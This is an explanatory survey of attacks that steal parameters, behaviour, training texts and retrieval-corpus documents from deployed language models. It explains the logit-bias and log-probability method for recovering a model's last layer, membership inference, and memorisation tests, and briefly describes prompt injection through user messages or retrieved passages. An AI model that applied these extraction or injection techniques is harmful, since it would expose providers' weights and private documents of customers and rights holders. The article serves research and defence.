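# Model stealing and data stealing: what can be extracted from deployed language-model systems

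## Four things a deployed language model can give away

Model stealing means using a machine-learning model's answers to recover its parameters (the numbers it computes with) or to build a working copy of it. Data stealing means using the answers to recover texts used to train or run the system. Both problems arise because companies often keep a model secret but sell access to it. A language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) runs on its provider's servers, and customers' programs reach it through an API, an interface that accepts a text called a prompt and returns an answer. Anyone who can query the model can also collect and study its answers.

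A deployed language-model system can leak four things: the model's parameters (the numbers learned in training that determine its output), the model's behaviour, the data its provider trained it on, and the documents the system looks up while answering. The literature often groups these together. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, classify the recovery of training texts as model extraction because the texts come out of the model. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, a review of 120 studies, treat looked-up documents and training data as the same class of asset. Both groupings are defensible, but each combines things that have different owners and leak by different routes.

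### One question through a support assistant

Suppose a customer asks the support assistant on an electronics retailer's website whether the warranty covers a cracked screen. The retailer rents a language model through an API and connects the model to its own manuals, policies and old support tickets. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced this design under the name retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

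Before any customer uses the system, software cleans the documents and cuts them into short passages, as Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) describe in *SoK*. An embedding model then converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages about similar things get similar lists. The lists go into a database built for similarity search, and the documents behind them form the retrieval corpus. Lewis and colleagues used Wikipedia as the corpus for their system, cut into 21 million passages of up to 100 words.

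When the question comes in, a component called the retriever computes its embedding and looks for the nearest passages. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, write this step as

$$R(q, D) = \{d \in D : \mathrm{dist}(e_q, e_d) \text{ is among the } k \text{ smallest}\}$$

where $q$ is the question, $D$ the corpus, $e_q$ and $e_d$ the embeddings, and $k$ a number the operator chooses (their default was 2). For the cracked screen, the retriever might return a paragraph of the warranty terms and an old ticket about a similar complaint. The system then places the passages and the question one after the other and hands the whole text to the generator, the language model $M$, whose answer is $a = M(R(q,D) \,\|\, q)$. The double bar stands for plain concatenation. In this basic design nothing shortens or disguises the passages on the way.

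The generator splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one new token at a time. Most of its parameters serve to turn the input $p$ into an internal vector $g(p)$, whose length researchers call the hidden dimension. A last layer, a matrix $W$ with one row for every token in the vocabulary, turns that vector into logits, one raw score per possible next token. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

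$$f(p) = \mathrm{softmax}(W \cdot g(p))$$

The system picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The notation comes from *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), which showed how to recover that last layer through an API. The interface determines how much of the calculation an outsider can observe. Zhou and colleagues list what may be visible: the text, sometimes the probabilities of the most likely tokens, embeddings, and the time the answer takes. The retailer's customer normally sees only text.

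The input also holds the retailer's standing instructions, such as keeping other customers' tickets private. The generator receives these instructions, the customer's message and the retrieved passages as tokens in a single sequence. Zhou and colleagues point out that current models have no mechanism that enforces a ranking among the three. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by putting an instruction where the system expects data, and the model follows it. The instruction may be in the customer's own message or in a document that the retriever fetches later.

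### Where each asset sits, and who loses by its theft

| Asset | Where it sits | Who owns it | Who is harmed | What a successful theft looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | In files on the provider's servers | The model's provider | The provider, which paid for the training | The attacker holds some or all of the numbers, or numbers that do the same work |
| Behaviour | In no file: it is the pattern of answers that every user sees | The provider, as far as anyone can own it | The provider, whose product now has a cheaper rival | Another model answers as the original does, or equally well |
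| Training data | In the provider's archives, and partly encoded in the parameters | Writers, publishers and other rights holders; sometimes the provider | Rights holders, and people whose details the texts contain | A training text comes out word for word, or nearly so |
| Retrieval corpus | In a database that the deploying company controls; a few passages enter the model's input with each question | The deploying company | The company, and the customers, patients or staff in its documents | A stored passage reaches someone whom the company did not mean to show it to |

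An attacker could in principle extract all four through the same chat window, but the victims differ. A competitor who copies the rented model causes the retailer no direct loss, and a stranger who extracts the whole ticket archive leaves the provider's model as secret as before.

A retrieval system exists to tell people what is in its corpus, so a customer who learns the warranty terms from the assistant has stolen nothing. Without a policy on what the system may disclose, it is hard to say what would count as theft. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, therefore define protected knowledge by reference to a disclosure policy. The content may support an answer, and a leak occurs when the system releases more of it than the policy permits.

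### Encoded in the parameters, or copied into the input

A training text can appear in an answer only if training encoded it in the model's parameters, which have limited capacity. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured that capacity in *How much do language models memorize?* by training hundreds of models, many on random strings. Random strings contain no general pattern to learn, so a model must have memorised anything it retains about them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits from earlier research.

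Morris and colleagues compare this capacity with the training data of a recent model, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, about 7 terabytes on disk. At 3.6 bits each, its parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, or one two-thousandth of the text. The comparison is crude, since text compresses well and the largest model they trained had only 1.5 billion parameters. But even if the text were compressed tenfold, it would be almost two hundred times too big, so the model cannot store most of it word for word. A particular passage may still be memorized, because models memorize unevenly and are more likely to retain text that recurs often in the training data.

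A retrieved passage doesn't have to be stored in the model's parameters, because it appears word for word in the model's input when it answers. But Zeng and colleagues explain that a single message has to make the retriever fetch the wanted passage and also make the generator repeat it. Attacks designed to extract training data ignore the retriever, and attacks designed to reveal the system prompt target a text that never changes, so neither can be used here unchanged.

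The same document can be in a retrieval index or in the training data. If the retailer indexes its tickets, each one is available verbatim, and deleting a ticket from the index keeps the retriever from fetching it again. If the retailer instead fine-tunes a model on the tickets, which means continuing the model's training on them, they become training data. They are then harder to extract but also much harder to remove, since no entry in the parameters corresponds to a single ticket. Zhou and colleagues judge fine-tuning data to be at greater risk than the original training data because fine-tuning datasets are small and heavily duplicated.

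An answer doesn't show whether its words came from the model's training data or from its input, so experiments have to be designed to tell the two apart. Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, used three open models whose training data included emails from the energy company Enron. They attached a retrieval corpus of Wikipedia articles, after checking that it contained none of the email addresses and phone numbers they were looking for. They counted an address or number as a leak from training only if it was absent from everything in the model's input at that turn, including the attacker's prompt. Between 29% and 53% of the raw matches failed this test, and a study that only searched the answers for the addresses and numbers would have reported them as memorised.

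A RAG system can leak both its documents and its training data. Zeng and colleagues found that adding retrieved text made models reveal much less of their training data. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) measured how probable three open models made the original continuation of each of 50,000 public web texts, with and without a retrieved document placed before the text. Extraction fell overall, but many texts stayed extractable, and a smaller number became extractable only when the document was present.

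### Recovering a text, or only detecting it

Extraction means getting the system to output a stored or memorised text. Membership inference is a weaker attack, in which the attacker already has a candidate text and only tries to find out whether it is in the collection.

Confirming that a record is in the data can still do harm. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where knowing that someone's record is included reveals their diagnosis. Bodea and colleagues apply the term to both training sets and retrieval corpora, but attackers look for different evidence in each. The usual sign that a text was in the training data is that the model predicts it unusually well. Attackers need statistics to interpret this sign, since a text may be predictable for other reasons. To test whether a document is in a retrieval corpus, an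 attacker can ask questions that the system could answer well only with that document at hand. Xu and colleagues list this among several methods.

Xu and colleagues also distinguish extracting a chosen record from trying to recover as much as possible of a corpus whose contents the attacker does not know. Extracting a single record from the retailer's system exposes a customer, while recovering the corpus could give a competitor the whole archive of tickets.

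### Copying the numbers, or imitating the behaviour

"Model extraction" is similarly ambiguous. NIST defines it as an attempt to obtain the model's architecture and parameters, whereas Zhao and colleagues define it mainly as training a substitute that reproduces the original's answers. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues classified the possible goals in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), and their scheme is still the clearest available.

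An attacker who sees only a model's answers cannot recover an exact copy of its parameters, because many different sets of parameters produce identical answers. In a common type of network, one can multiply an internal unit's incoming weights by any positive number $c$ and divide its outgoing weights by $c$ without changing the network's answers. Reordering the units within a layer also leaves the answers unchanged. The most an attacker can hope for is a functionally equivalent model, one that agrees with the original on every possible input. Zhao and colleagues regard recovering all the parameters as impractical for models with billions of them.

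Fidelity and accuracy are weaker goals than functional equivalence. Fidelity is the probability that the copy agrees with the original on inputs of some chosen kind, and accuracy is the probability that the copy is right. The two goals conflict wherever the original makes mistakes. If the original gets a tax question wrong, a copy with perfect fidelity repeats the error and so can't be perfectly accurate. The definitions come from work on classifiers, where agreement means choosing the same label. For free text, evaluators must first decide how similar two answers have to be to count as agreeing.

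Whether an attacker needs accuracy or fidelity depends on the motive. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish theft, where the attacker wants the model's value without paying to develop it, from reconnaissance, where the attacker wants a private replica on which to practice attacks against the original. Accuracy is enough for a thief, who would welcome a copy that outperformed the original, but reconnaissance requires a copy that also reproduces the original's errors. Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, can serve either purpose, though competitors who use it on a large scale mostly want capability.

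Someone who wants the provider's exact weights has to steal the file that stores them, by burglary, with an insider's help or by breaking into the network. This is a serious risk, but preventing it is a matter of ordinary computer and physical security. Limits on what the API returns don't help, because the thief never needs to query the model.

### Where the two lines of research began

NIST credits Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues with the first model-stealing attacks, published in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), although earlier researchers had worked out how to recover simple linear classifiers. The 2016 attacks targeted small prediction models on the cloud services of Amazon and BigML, which returned a confidence value with each answer. For a logistic regression on $d$ input features, the confidence is $c = 1/(1+e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)})$, where $x$ is the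 input and the weights $w$ and the constant $\beta$ are secret. Rearranging this gives the linear equation $\ln(c/(1-c)) = w \cdot x + \beta$. Each query supplies one such equation, so $d+1$ queries are generally enough to solve for the $d+1$ unknowns.

Researchers copied a digit-recognition model on Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds. The hardest of the four models they copied took 4,013 queries. Each copy agreed with the original on all the inputs tested. The researchers had trained the original models in their own accounts. When they assumed a service that returned only labels, their attacks needed up to a hundred times as many queries, which was early evidence that the difficulty of copying a model depends heavily on what its API returns.

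Florian Tramèr also worked on the paper that opened the other line of research, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020). It showed that a language model can memorise some of its training documents even if it memorises little of the average one. The earlier view was that a model could not have memorised much of any one document if it was trained on a huge corpus and performed about as well on new text as on its training text. The researchers had GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, generate a large amount of text. They then picked out samples to which GPT-2 assigned a much higher probability than a comparison, such as a second language model, would suggest. Of 1,800 candidates, more than 600 were verbatim training text, which OpenAI helped to confirm. One contained a person's name, address, email address, and phone and fax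 numbers.

Carlini and colleagues counted a text as extractable if some prompt makes the model produce it. They noticed that this technically makes every sentence extractable, because a model will usually repeat a sentence when asked to, so they used only short prompts to exclude such cases. An attacker extracting text from a retrieval corpus relies on the same ability to repeat, but there the retriever supplies the sentence, and the attacker may never have seen it before.

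## Mathematical results: how much of a model its outputs reveal

The only parameters researchers have recovered exactly from a commercial language model are those in its last layer. Their method relies on that layer's input and output being different sizes, as they are in almost every language model.

### Why logits reveal the last layer

Multiplying the hidden vector $g(p)$ by $W$ turns $h$ numbers into $v$ logits, one per token in the vocabulary, and $v$ is usually much larger than $h$. The smallest version of LLaMA, a family of open models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096. So each list of 32,000 logits contains at most 4,096 independent numbers, which determine the rest.

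A toy model with a hidden dimension of 2 and four tokens, A to D, makes this concrete. Let its last layer be

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A hidden vector $(a, b)$ then produces the logits $(a,\; b,\; a+b,\; a-b)$. Suppose three prompts lead to the hidden vectors $(2,1)$, $(1,3)$ and $(3,-1)$. An outsider never sees these vectors, only the logits:

$$(2, 1, 3, 1) \qquad (1, 3, 4, -2) \qquad (3, -1, 2, 4)$$

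The third list is twice the first minus the second. Any further prompt would also give a weighted sum of the first two lists, because all the lists lie in the same two-dimensional plane inside a four-dimensional space. The outsider can conclude that $h = 2$ without knowing anything else about the model.

For a real model, the outsider sends many random prompts and writes the resulting logit lists as the columns of a matrix $Q$. This matrix equals $W \cdot H$, where the columns of $H$ are the unseen hidden vectors, so its rank (the number of independent columns) can't exceed $h$. The rank equals $h$ if there are enough varied prompts and $W$ has full rank. To find the rank, the outsider computes the singular values of $Q$, which measure how far the columns spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions. In the toy case they are about 6.7, 5.5 and 0, so the columns fill two directions.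 Because computers round numbers, the surplus singular values are usually tiny instead of zero, so the outsider looks for a sudden drop.

The same data reveal $W$, with one ambiguity. In the toy case the outsider can simply take the first two logit lists as the columns of a candidate matrix:

$$\tilde{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \\ 3 & 4 \\ 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix} = W \cdot G, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

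The true layer and the candidate differ by an invertible matrix $G$ that the outsider doesn't know. A model that used $\tilde{W}$ and hidden vectors $G^{-1} g(p)$ would give the same logits for every prompt, so no number of queries can show which of the two the system uses. Queries can still reveal facts that hold for both matrices, such as that the row for token C is the sum of the rows for A and B, but not the lengths of the rows or the angles between them.

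*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* tested the method on six open models, taking the candidate matrix from the singular value decomposition because that is more accurate than using raw outputs. The estimated hidden dimension was exact or off by one for five of them. For the sixth, the small version of GPT-2, the method gave 757 instead of 768. That model uses only 757 dimensions at its normal precision, and the rest appeared when the researchers ran it at higher precision. The recovered matrices were close to the real ones, with typical errors between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for a randomly initialised matrix. To make this comparison, the researchers had to find the best $G$ using the true weights, which a real attacker would not have.

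### Rebuilding the logits from a restricted API

The researchers knew of no commercial API that returned full logit lists. In 2023 OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities that softmax produces) for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a number, called a logit bias, to the logits of up to 300 tokens. Developers use this setting to ban or encourage a word. An attacker could combine the two features to reconstruct the full logit list.

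The log-probability of a token is its logit minus a term that is the same for all tokens, the logarithm of $N = \sum_j e^{z_j}$, where $z_j$ is the logit of token $j$ after any bias. Let $R$ be the most likely token for some prompt. The attacker picks another token $i$ and gives it a bias $B$ large enough to push it into the top five. The API then reports

$$y_i = z_i + B - \log N \qquad \text{and} \qquad y_R = z_R - \log N$$

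with $z_i$ and $z_R$ the original logits. Subtracting removes the unknown $N$ and leaves $z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$. In the toy model, the first prompt gives token A a logit of 2 and token C a logit of 3. With a bias of 10 on A, the API would report A as 9 above C, and taking off the 10 gives $-1$, the true gap.

Each query can measure four tokens against the reference, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 25,000 queries per prompt. The attacker learns only the logits relative to $R$, but these differences are still linear in the hidden vector, so the rank argument applies unchanged. An attacker who wants only the hidden dimension can avoid most of the queries by measuring slightly more than $h$ tokens per prompt instead of the whole vocabulary.

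Hiding the log-probabilities doesn't stop the attack if users can still set a bias on tokens. The attacker can raise a token's bias until the model first chooses it, and that bias equals the gap between the token's logit and the top token's logit. The best version of this search took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query for the method above, and was slightly less precise.

### What the attack recovered from OpenAI's models

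With OpenAI's permission, the researchers ran the attack on five models that were on sale on 1 January 2024. They extracted the complete last layer of the two oldest, ada and babbage. For the other three, they only estimated what extracting the layer would cost, to keep those weights secret.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
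| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct. The researchers also worked with the company to check the extracted weights of ada and babbage, which closely matched the real ones once aligned by the best $G$. This is unusually strong evidence for an attack on a secret model, since outsiders can rarely check their answers, but it concerns old and small models. OpenAI had already deprecated the first three when the paper came out, so it allowed their dimensions to be published.

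The researchers also worked out a detail of ada and babbage's architecture from the models' stored outputs. Language models rescale the hidden vector just before the last layer, using one of two common procedures. One of these removes a dimension, which shows up in the singular values, so the researchers could tell which procedure the two models used.

According to the researchers' own post about *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, they found the method in 2020 but only realised in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They warned the affected companies in December. Google changed its API after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted queries that combine log-probabilities with a logit bias, which makes the attack much more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so its models were not exposed to this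 attack. In a forum thread titled *Logit_bias does not work now*, one customer reported that after OpenAI's change the bias still influenced which token the model chose, but no longer altered the log-probabilities that the API returned. The subtraction described above needs those altered values.

Providers could also replace the logit bias with a list of banned tokens, add noise to the logits, or pad the last layer with dummy dimensions so that the model looks wider than it is. The researchers made the small GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, look like a model with 1,024. Removing the logit bias is the surest defence, but developers would lose a useful way to control what a model writes.

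Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, they collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024 and saw the singular values drop between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They took the true dimension to be 4,096, arguing that designers usually choose a power of two and that faulty outputs can only raise the estimate. They then guessed that the model uses about 7 billion parameters for each token, like most known models of that width. Both inferences are uncertain. The confirmed dimension of babbage-002 is 1,536, which is not a power of two, and OpenAI has asked that GPT-3.5's dimension stay unpublished, so outsiders cannot check the guess.

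Finlayson and colleagues were more interested in what customers could do with the method. The subspace in which a model's logits lie is different for every model, and even for successive versions of one model during training, so customers can use it as a signature. If a provider's logits change but the subspace stays the same, something other than the last layer has changed, such as a hidden instruction or an earlier layer. If the subspace changes as well, the provider has probably retrained the whole model. Once a customer has mapped the subspace, reconstructing each further output takes about 800 API calls instead of 25,000 or more. Finlayson and colleagues argued that the benefits of this kind of auditing outweighed the loss of secrecy, because a competitor can't improve its own model by learning another's hidden dimension.

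### How small a part the last layer is

In the LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, $W$ has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or about 131 million numbers, which is about 2% of the model's parameters. In the version with 65 billion parameters, the hidden dimension doubles to 8,192 and so does the size of $W$, but its share falls to 0.4% because the rest of the network grows faster. The recovery of $W$ is also incomplete because $G$ is unknown. In the smaller model, $G$ has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, nearly 17 million, so about an eighth of the numbers in $W$ remain undetermined.

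### Why the method stops at one layer

Recovering $W$ also gives the attacker the hidden vectors, up to the same unknown $G$. The attacker can't treat these vectors as the outputs of a shorter network and repeat the attack one layer down, because the layers below contain nonlinear functions, for which the rank argument fails.

A simple nonlinear function, common in older networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. For the inputs 1 and −1 it returns 1 and 0, which add up to 1, but for their sum, 0, it returns 0. The output for a mixture of inputs is no longer the same mixture of their outputs, so the attacker can't express new observations in terms of old ones. The functions in current language models are smoother but have the same effect. The researchers who developed the 2024 attack wrote that a single nonlinearity is enough to break the attack and that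 they saw no obvious way around this.

That rules out only one method. Earlier researchers recovered all the layers of small networks built from the function just described. They found the exact inputs where a unit switches between zero and its normal behaviour, by feeding in arbitrary real numbers and reading the outputs at high precision. A language model accepts only whole tokens and returns rounded numbers, and it is many orders of magnitude larger than the networks these methods can handle.

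*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) examines whether a model's outputs even contain the information an attacker would need. It proposes no new attack. Khilar studied a toy network with a hidden dimension of 64 and a nonlinear block of 32 units beneath the last layer. The block's inputs vary in only 8 independent directions, so the parts of its 32 × 64 weight matrix that act on the other 56 directions have no effect. These parts amount to 1,792 of the matrix's 2,048 numbers, or 87.5%, and changing them by large amounts left the outputs identical to within rounding error. Adding two units that cancel each other out also changed nothing, so the outputs don't even determine how many units the block has.

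Khilar concludes that the attack stops at one layer because the lower layers are largely unidentifiable, not because nobody has found the right method. This is convincing for exact recovery of the parameters, at least in the toy model. The 87.5% is 56 divided by 64, so it follows from the choice of 8 directions, and the corresponding share for a commercial model is unknown. Khilar leaves a theorem for realistic architectures open. The argument matters less if a thief only wants a functionally equivalent model, because the thief can then give random values to any weights that never affect an output. The obstacle to that more modest goal is still that nobody knows how to do the calculation.

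When Khilar added noise to the toy network's logits, the hidden dimension was still recoverable with noise as large as the logits, but the error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise. Adding noise may therefore protect the weights but not the hidden dimension. The toy network also showed that an attacker could learn a little about the block below without recovering any of its weights. The hidden vectors lay on a curved surface that had only about 8 dimensions but needed 40 to contain it, much as a circle is a one-dimensional curve that needs a plane to contain it. That gap is a sign of a nonlinear bottleneck underneath, and the singular values alone don't show it.

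### Later attempts to recover more

An attacker can determine the last layer somewhat more precisely. Because a model rescales the hidden vector to a fixed length before the last layer, all hidden vectors lie on a sphere, and multiplication by $W$ stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. An attacker who works out the ellipsoid's shape narrows the unknown $G$ from any invertible matrix to a rotation. The outputs can't reveal the rotation, because rotating the hidden vectors throughout the network and reversing the rotation in $W$ leaves the outputs unchanged. For a hidden dimension of 4,096, this refinement eliminates about half of the 17 million remaining unknowns.

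Collecting enough outputs to recover a large model's ellipsoid is expensive. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) calculated that the number of outputs needed grows with the square of the hidden dimension, and the cost of the queries slightly faster than its cube. At OpenAI's prices of September 2025, the queries would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. For a 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4 Turbo's price, they would cost more than $16 million. Fitting the ellipsoid to the outputs is harder still. Extrapolating from tests in up to 256 dimensions, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that it would take thousands of years on 64 processors for a 70-billion-parameter model, though they warn against taking this too literally. The largest ellipsoid they checked against the true parameters came from a model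 with 1 million parameters and a hidden dimension of 64. They see the difficulty as useful, because nobody without the weights can feasibly fake an output that lies on a large model's ellipsoid. A provider could give the ellipsoid to a trusted third party, who could check whether a disputed output came from the model.

An attacker may be able to determine the rotation if the provider stores each weight in only 4 or 8 bits, as providers often do. Of the infinitely many matrices $W \cdot G$, only one should then have entries that are all permitted values. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* raised this possibility but did not try to find the matrix, and no known algorithm solves that problem efficiently in general.

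No later study appears to have recovered more than this from a commercial model. Zhou and colleagues, whose search ran to June 2026, list only the two 2024 papers under exact parameter recovery.

Other researchers have applied the same mathematics to the model's input. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses the fact that output probabilities determine the hidden vector, up to a linear transformation, as a step towards reconstructing a hidden prompt. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the 20 highest logits, about as many as an API may return, predicted features of the input that the question had not asked about, with accuracy above chance but below that achieved with fuller access. In a retrieval system the input includes the fetched passages, so a company that passes log-probabilities on to its users could also be giving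 them hints about its documents, though such hints reveal far less than the text of a passage.

### What commercial APIs return in 2026

OpenAI still offers both features the attack used, though not on every model. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its chat interfaces, listed a bias from −100 to 100 and log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each position. It said that support varied, particularly for newer reasoning models, which write out working before they answer. An OpenAI help page from December 2026 also limits the bias to "supported" models.

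Developers who posted tests in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* in spring 2026 reported that some GPT-5 models rejected requests for log-probabilities with the message that reasoning models do not support them. Several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 did return the log-probability of the chosen token when the developers switched reasoning off, but requests for two or more alternatives often ended in a server error. In July 2025, Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, listed both log-probabilities and logit bias as unsupported with reasoning models. The only available evidence for GPT-6 Astra is weaker and comes from EvoLink, which resells access to models and lists requests for log-probabilities as rejected.

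*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced in July 2025 that the Gemini models on Google's cloud service would provide log-probabilities, so that developers could see which alternatives a model had considered. By August 2026, the newer models no longer provided them. J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, and was told that the Gemini 3 models no longer return log-probabilities and that the system was working as intended.

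The faster 2024 version of the attack therefore gets little usable data from the newest models. The slow search needs only a logit bias, so it remains possible in principle wherever a provider still offers one. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the search needs far fewer queries per output after the first few thousand outputs, because an attacker who has mapped the subspace can calculate most of each later output.

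An attacker who recovered all of $W$ still could not answer prompts with it, because $W$ needs the hidden vectors that the rest of the network computes. A competitor who wants a usable copy does better with distillation. The layer doesn't help in stealing training texts either, and none of these studies recovered one from it.

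## Statistical theory: when a reproduced text proves memorisation

A language model can output a passage from its training data because it memorised the passage, because the passage is so predictable that any good model would write it, or because the prompt contained it. The output looks the same in all three cases, but the model's parameters encode the passage only if it was memorised.

A model can reproduce text it wasn't trained on by copying it from the prompt. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data is public, to repeat the openings of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from its training data and 3,000 from after its training cutoff. It repeated 70.1% of the training texts and 70.6% of the unseen ones exactly.

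A published test for memorisation has a similar problem. It searches for a prompt that is shorter than the target text and makes the model produce it. After loosening the success criterion slightly, Cooper and colleagues got Llama 2, an older Meta model, to produce both a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training. The prompt that produced Brunson's remark contained some of his own words.

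### What researchers count as extraction

The most common measurement is discoverable extraction. A researcher who has the training data gives the model the beginning of a training passage and checks whether it continues with exactly the original words. The model normally uses greedy decoding, always picking the most probable next token. The continuation is usually at least 50 tokens long, or about 37 words. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that, within each of three model families, larger models memorised two to five times as much as smaller ones.

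A real attacker rarely has the training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) therefore defines a text as extractably memorised if an attacker without access to the data can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it. This definition is closer to real theft, but it makes memorisation harder to measure, since a failed attack may only mean that the attacker hasn't found the right prompt.

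Both definitions are binary, but most deployed models choose their tokens partly at random, and users can ask again. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) proposes calling a text extractable at $(n, p)$ if the probability of producing it at least once in $n$ attempts is $p$ or more.

### From the probability of a token to the number of attempts

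The probability that a model continues a prompt $x$ with the tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_\ell$ is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, each given everything before it:

$$q(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{\ell} q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Small differences in per-token probability compound quickly. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, it produces a 50-token continuation with probability $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.6. At 0.9 per token, that probability falls to about 0.005, so an attacker needs roughly 200 attempts on average. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1 - (1-q)^n$, and the attacker needs about 580 attempts to raise it to 95%.

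A researcher who can run the model doesn't have to make these attempts, because one pass of the full text through the model gives the probability of every token. Hayes and colleagues checked this shortcut on 250 Wikipedia texts by generating 1,000 continuations of each, and the two methods agreed. An outsider who gets only text from the API has to sample. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to diffusion language models, multiplying the probabilities in the order the model fills in the tokens.

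Greedy decoding can miss texts that are easy to extract. In one example from Hayes and colleagues, the open model Pythia 12B reproduced the first 36 tokens of a 50-token continuation. The correct next token was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding selected a different one and diverged from the original. With random sampling, the model produced the whole continuation 16.2% of the time.

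### Comparing training texts with texts the model never saw

A high probability alone doesn't separate memorisation from predictability, since a model will also continue a count from 1 to 100 correctly. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare training texts with similar texts that the model cannot have memorised, which they call a matched comparison. The procedure has four steps:

1. The researcher fixes the model, the prompts, the way of choosing tokens and the score before looking at any results. The score may be the probability $q$ of the correct continuation.
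2. The researcher collects $N$ control texts from outside the training data that match the texts under test in source, format and length. Wikipedia entries from after the training cutoff can serve as controls for older entries.
3. The researcher chooses an acceptable false-positive rate $\alpha$, scores every control in the same way as the texts under test, and ranks the control scores from highest to lowest.
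4. The score at position $K = \lfloor \alpha (N+1) \rfloor$ becomes the threshold. The researcher claims memorisation only for texts that score strictly higher.

With 99 controls and a false-positive rate of 5%, $K$ is 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the threshold is the fifth-highest control score. If that score is 0.002, a text with probability 0.01 passes, but one that ties at 0.002 does not.

If an unseen text resembles the 99 controls, it is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places when the researcher ranks it with them. It must land in the top five to beat the fifth-highest control, which happens 5% of the time. Statisticians call this a conformal test. It requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed, but 99 controls cannot support a false-positive rate below 1%.

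The guarantee on the false-positive rate holds on average over possible sets of controls. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, the true rate would lie between about 0.03% and 0.2% for 95% of the sets a researcher might draw. The guarantee also applies to each text separately, so a researcher who tests 5,000 unseen texts at 0.1% should expect about five false positives. A text that the test does not flag may still be memorised, because a different prompt might make the model reproduce it.

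In 2020, Carlini and colleagues had to rule out prompts that ask the model to repeat a text. Such prompts need no special rule here because they raise the scores of the control texts as much as those of the training texts, so the threshold rises and no text passes the test.

The method's reliability depends on its controls. If they are less predictable than the texts under test, the threshold is too low and the real false-positive rate is higher than the stated one. If they contain undetected training text, the threshold rises, which hides memorisation but doesn't create false positives. Sometimes no close match exists, as with Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories, since there can be no new ones. Cooper and colleagues would then use other unseen mysteries or general English prose and qualify the claim accordingly.

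### Results for Wikipedia and for four books

Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 passages from its training data, taken from Wikipedia entries dated January 2021 to December 2023. Their controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and tested whether it produced the next 10 or 50.

| | Next 10 tokens | Next 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
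| Training passages reproduced with greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive rate, from the unseen passages | 1.84% | 0.04% |
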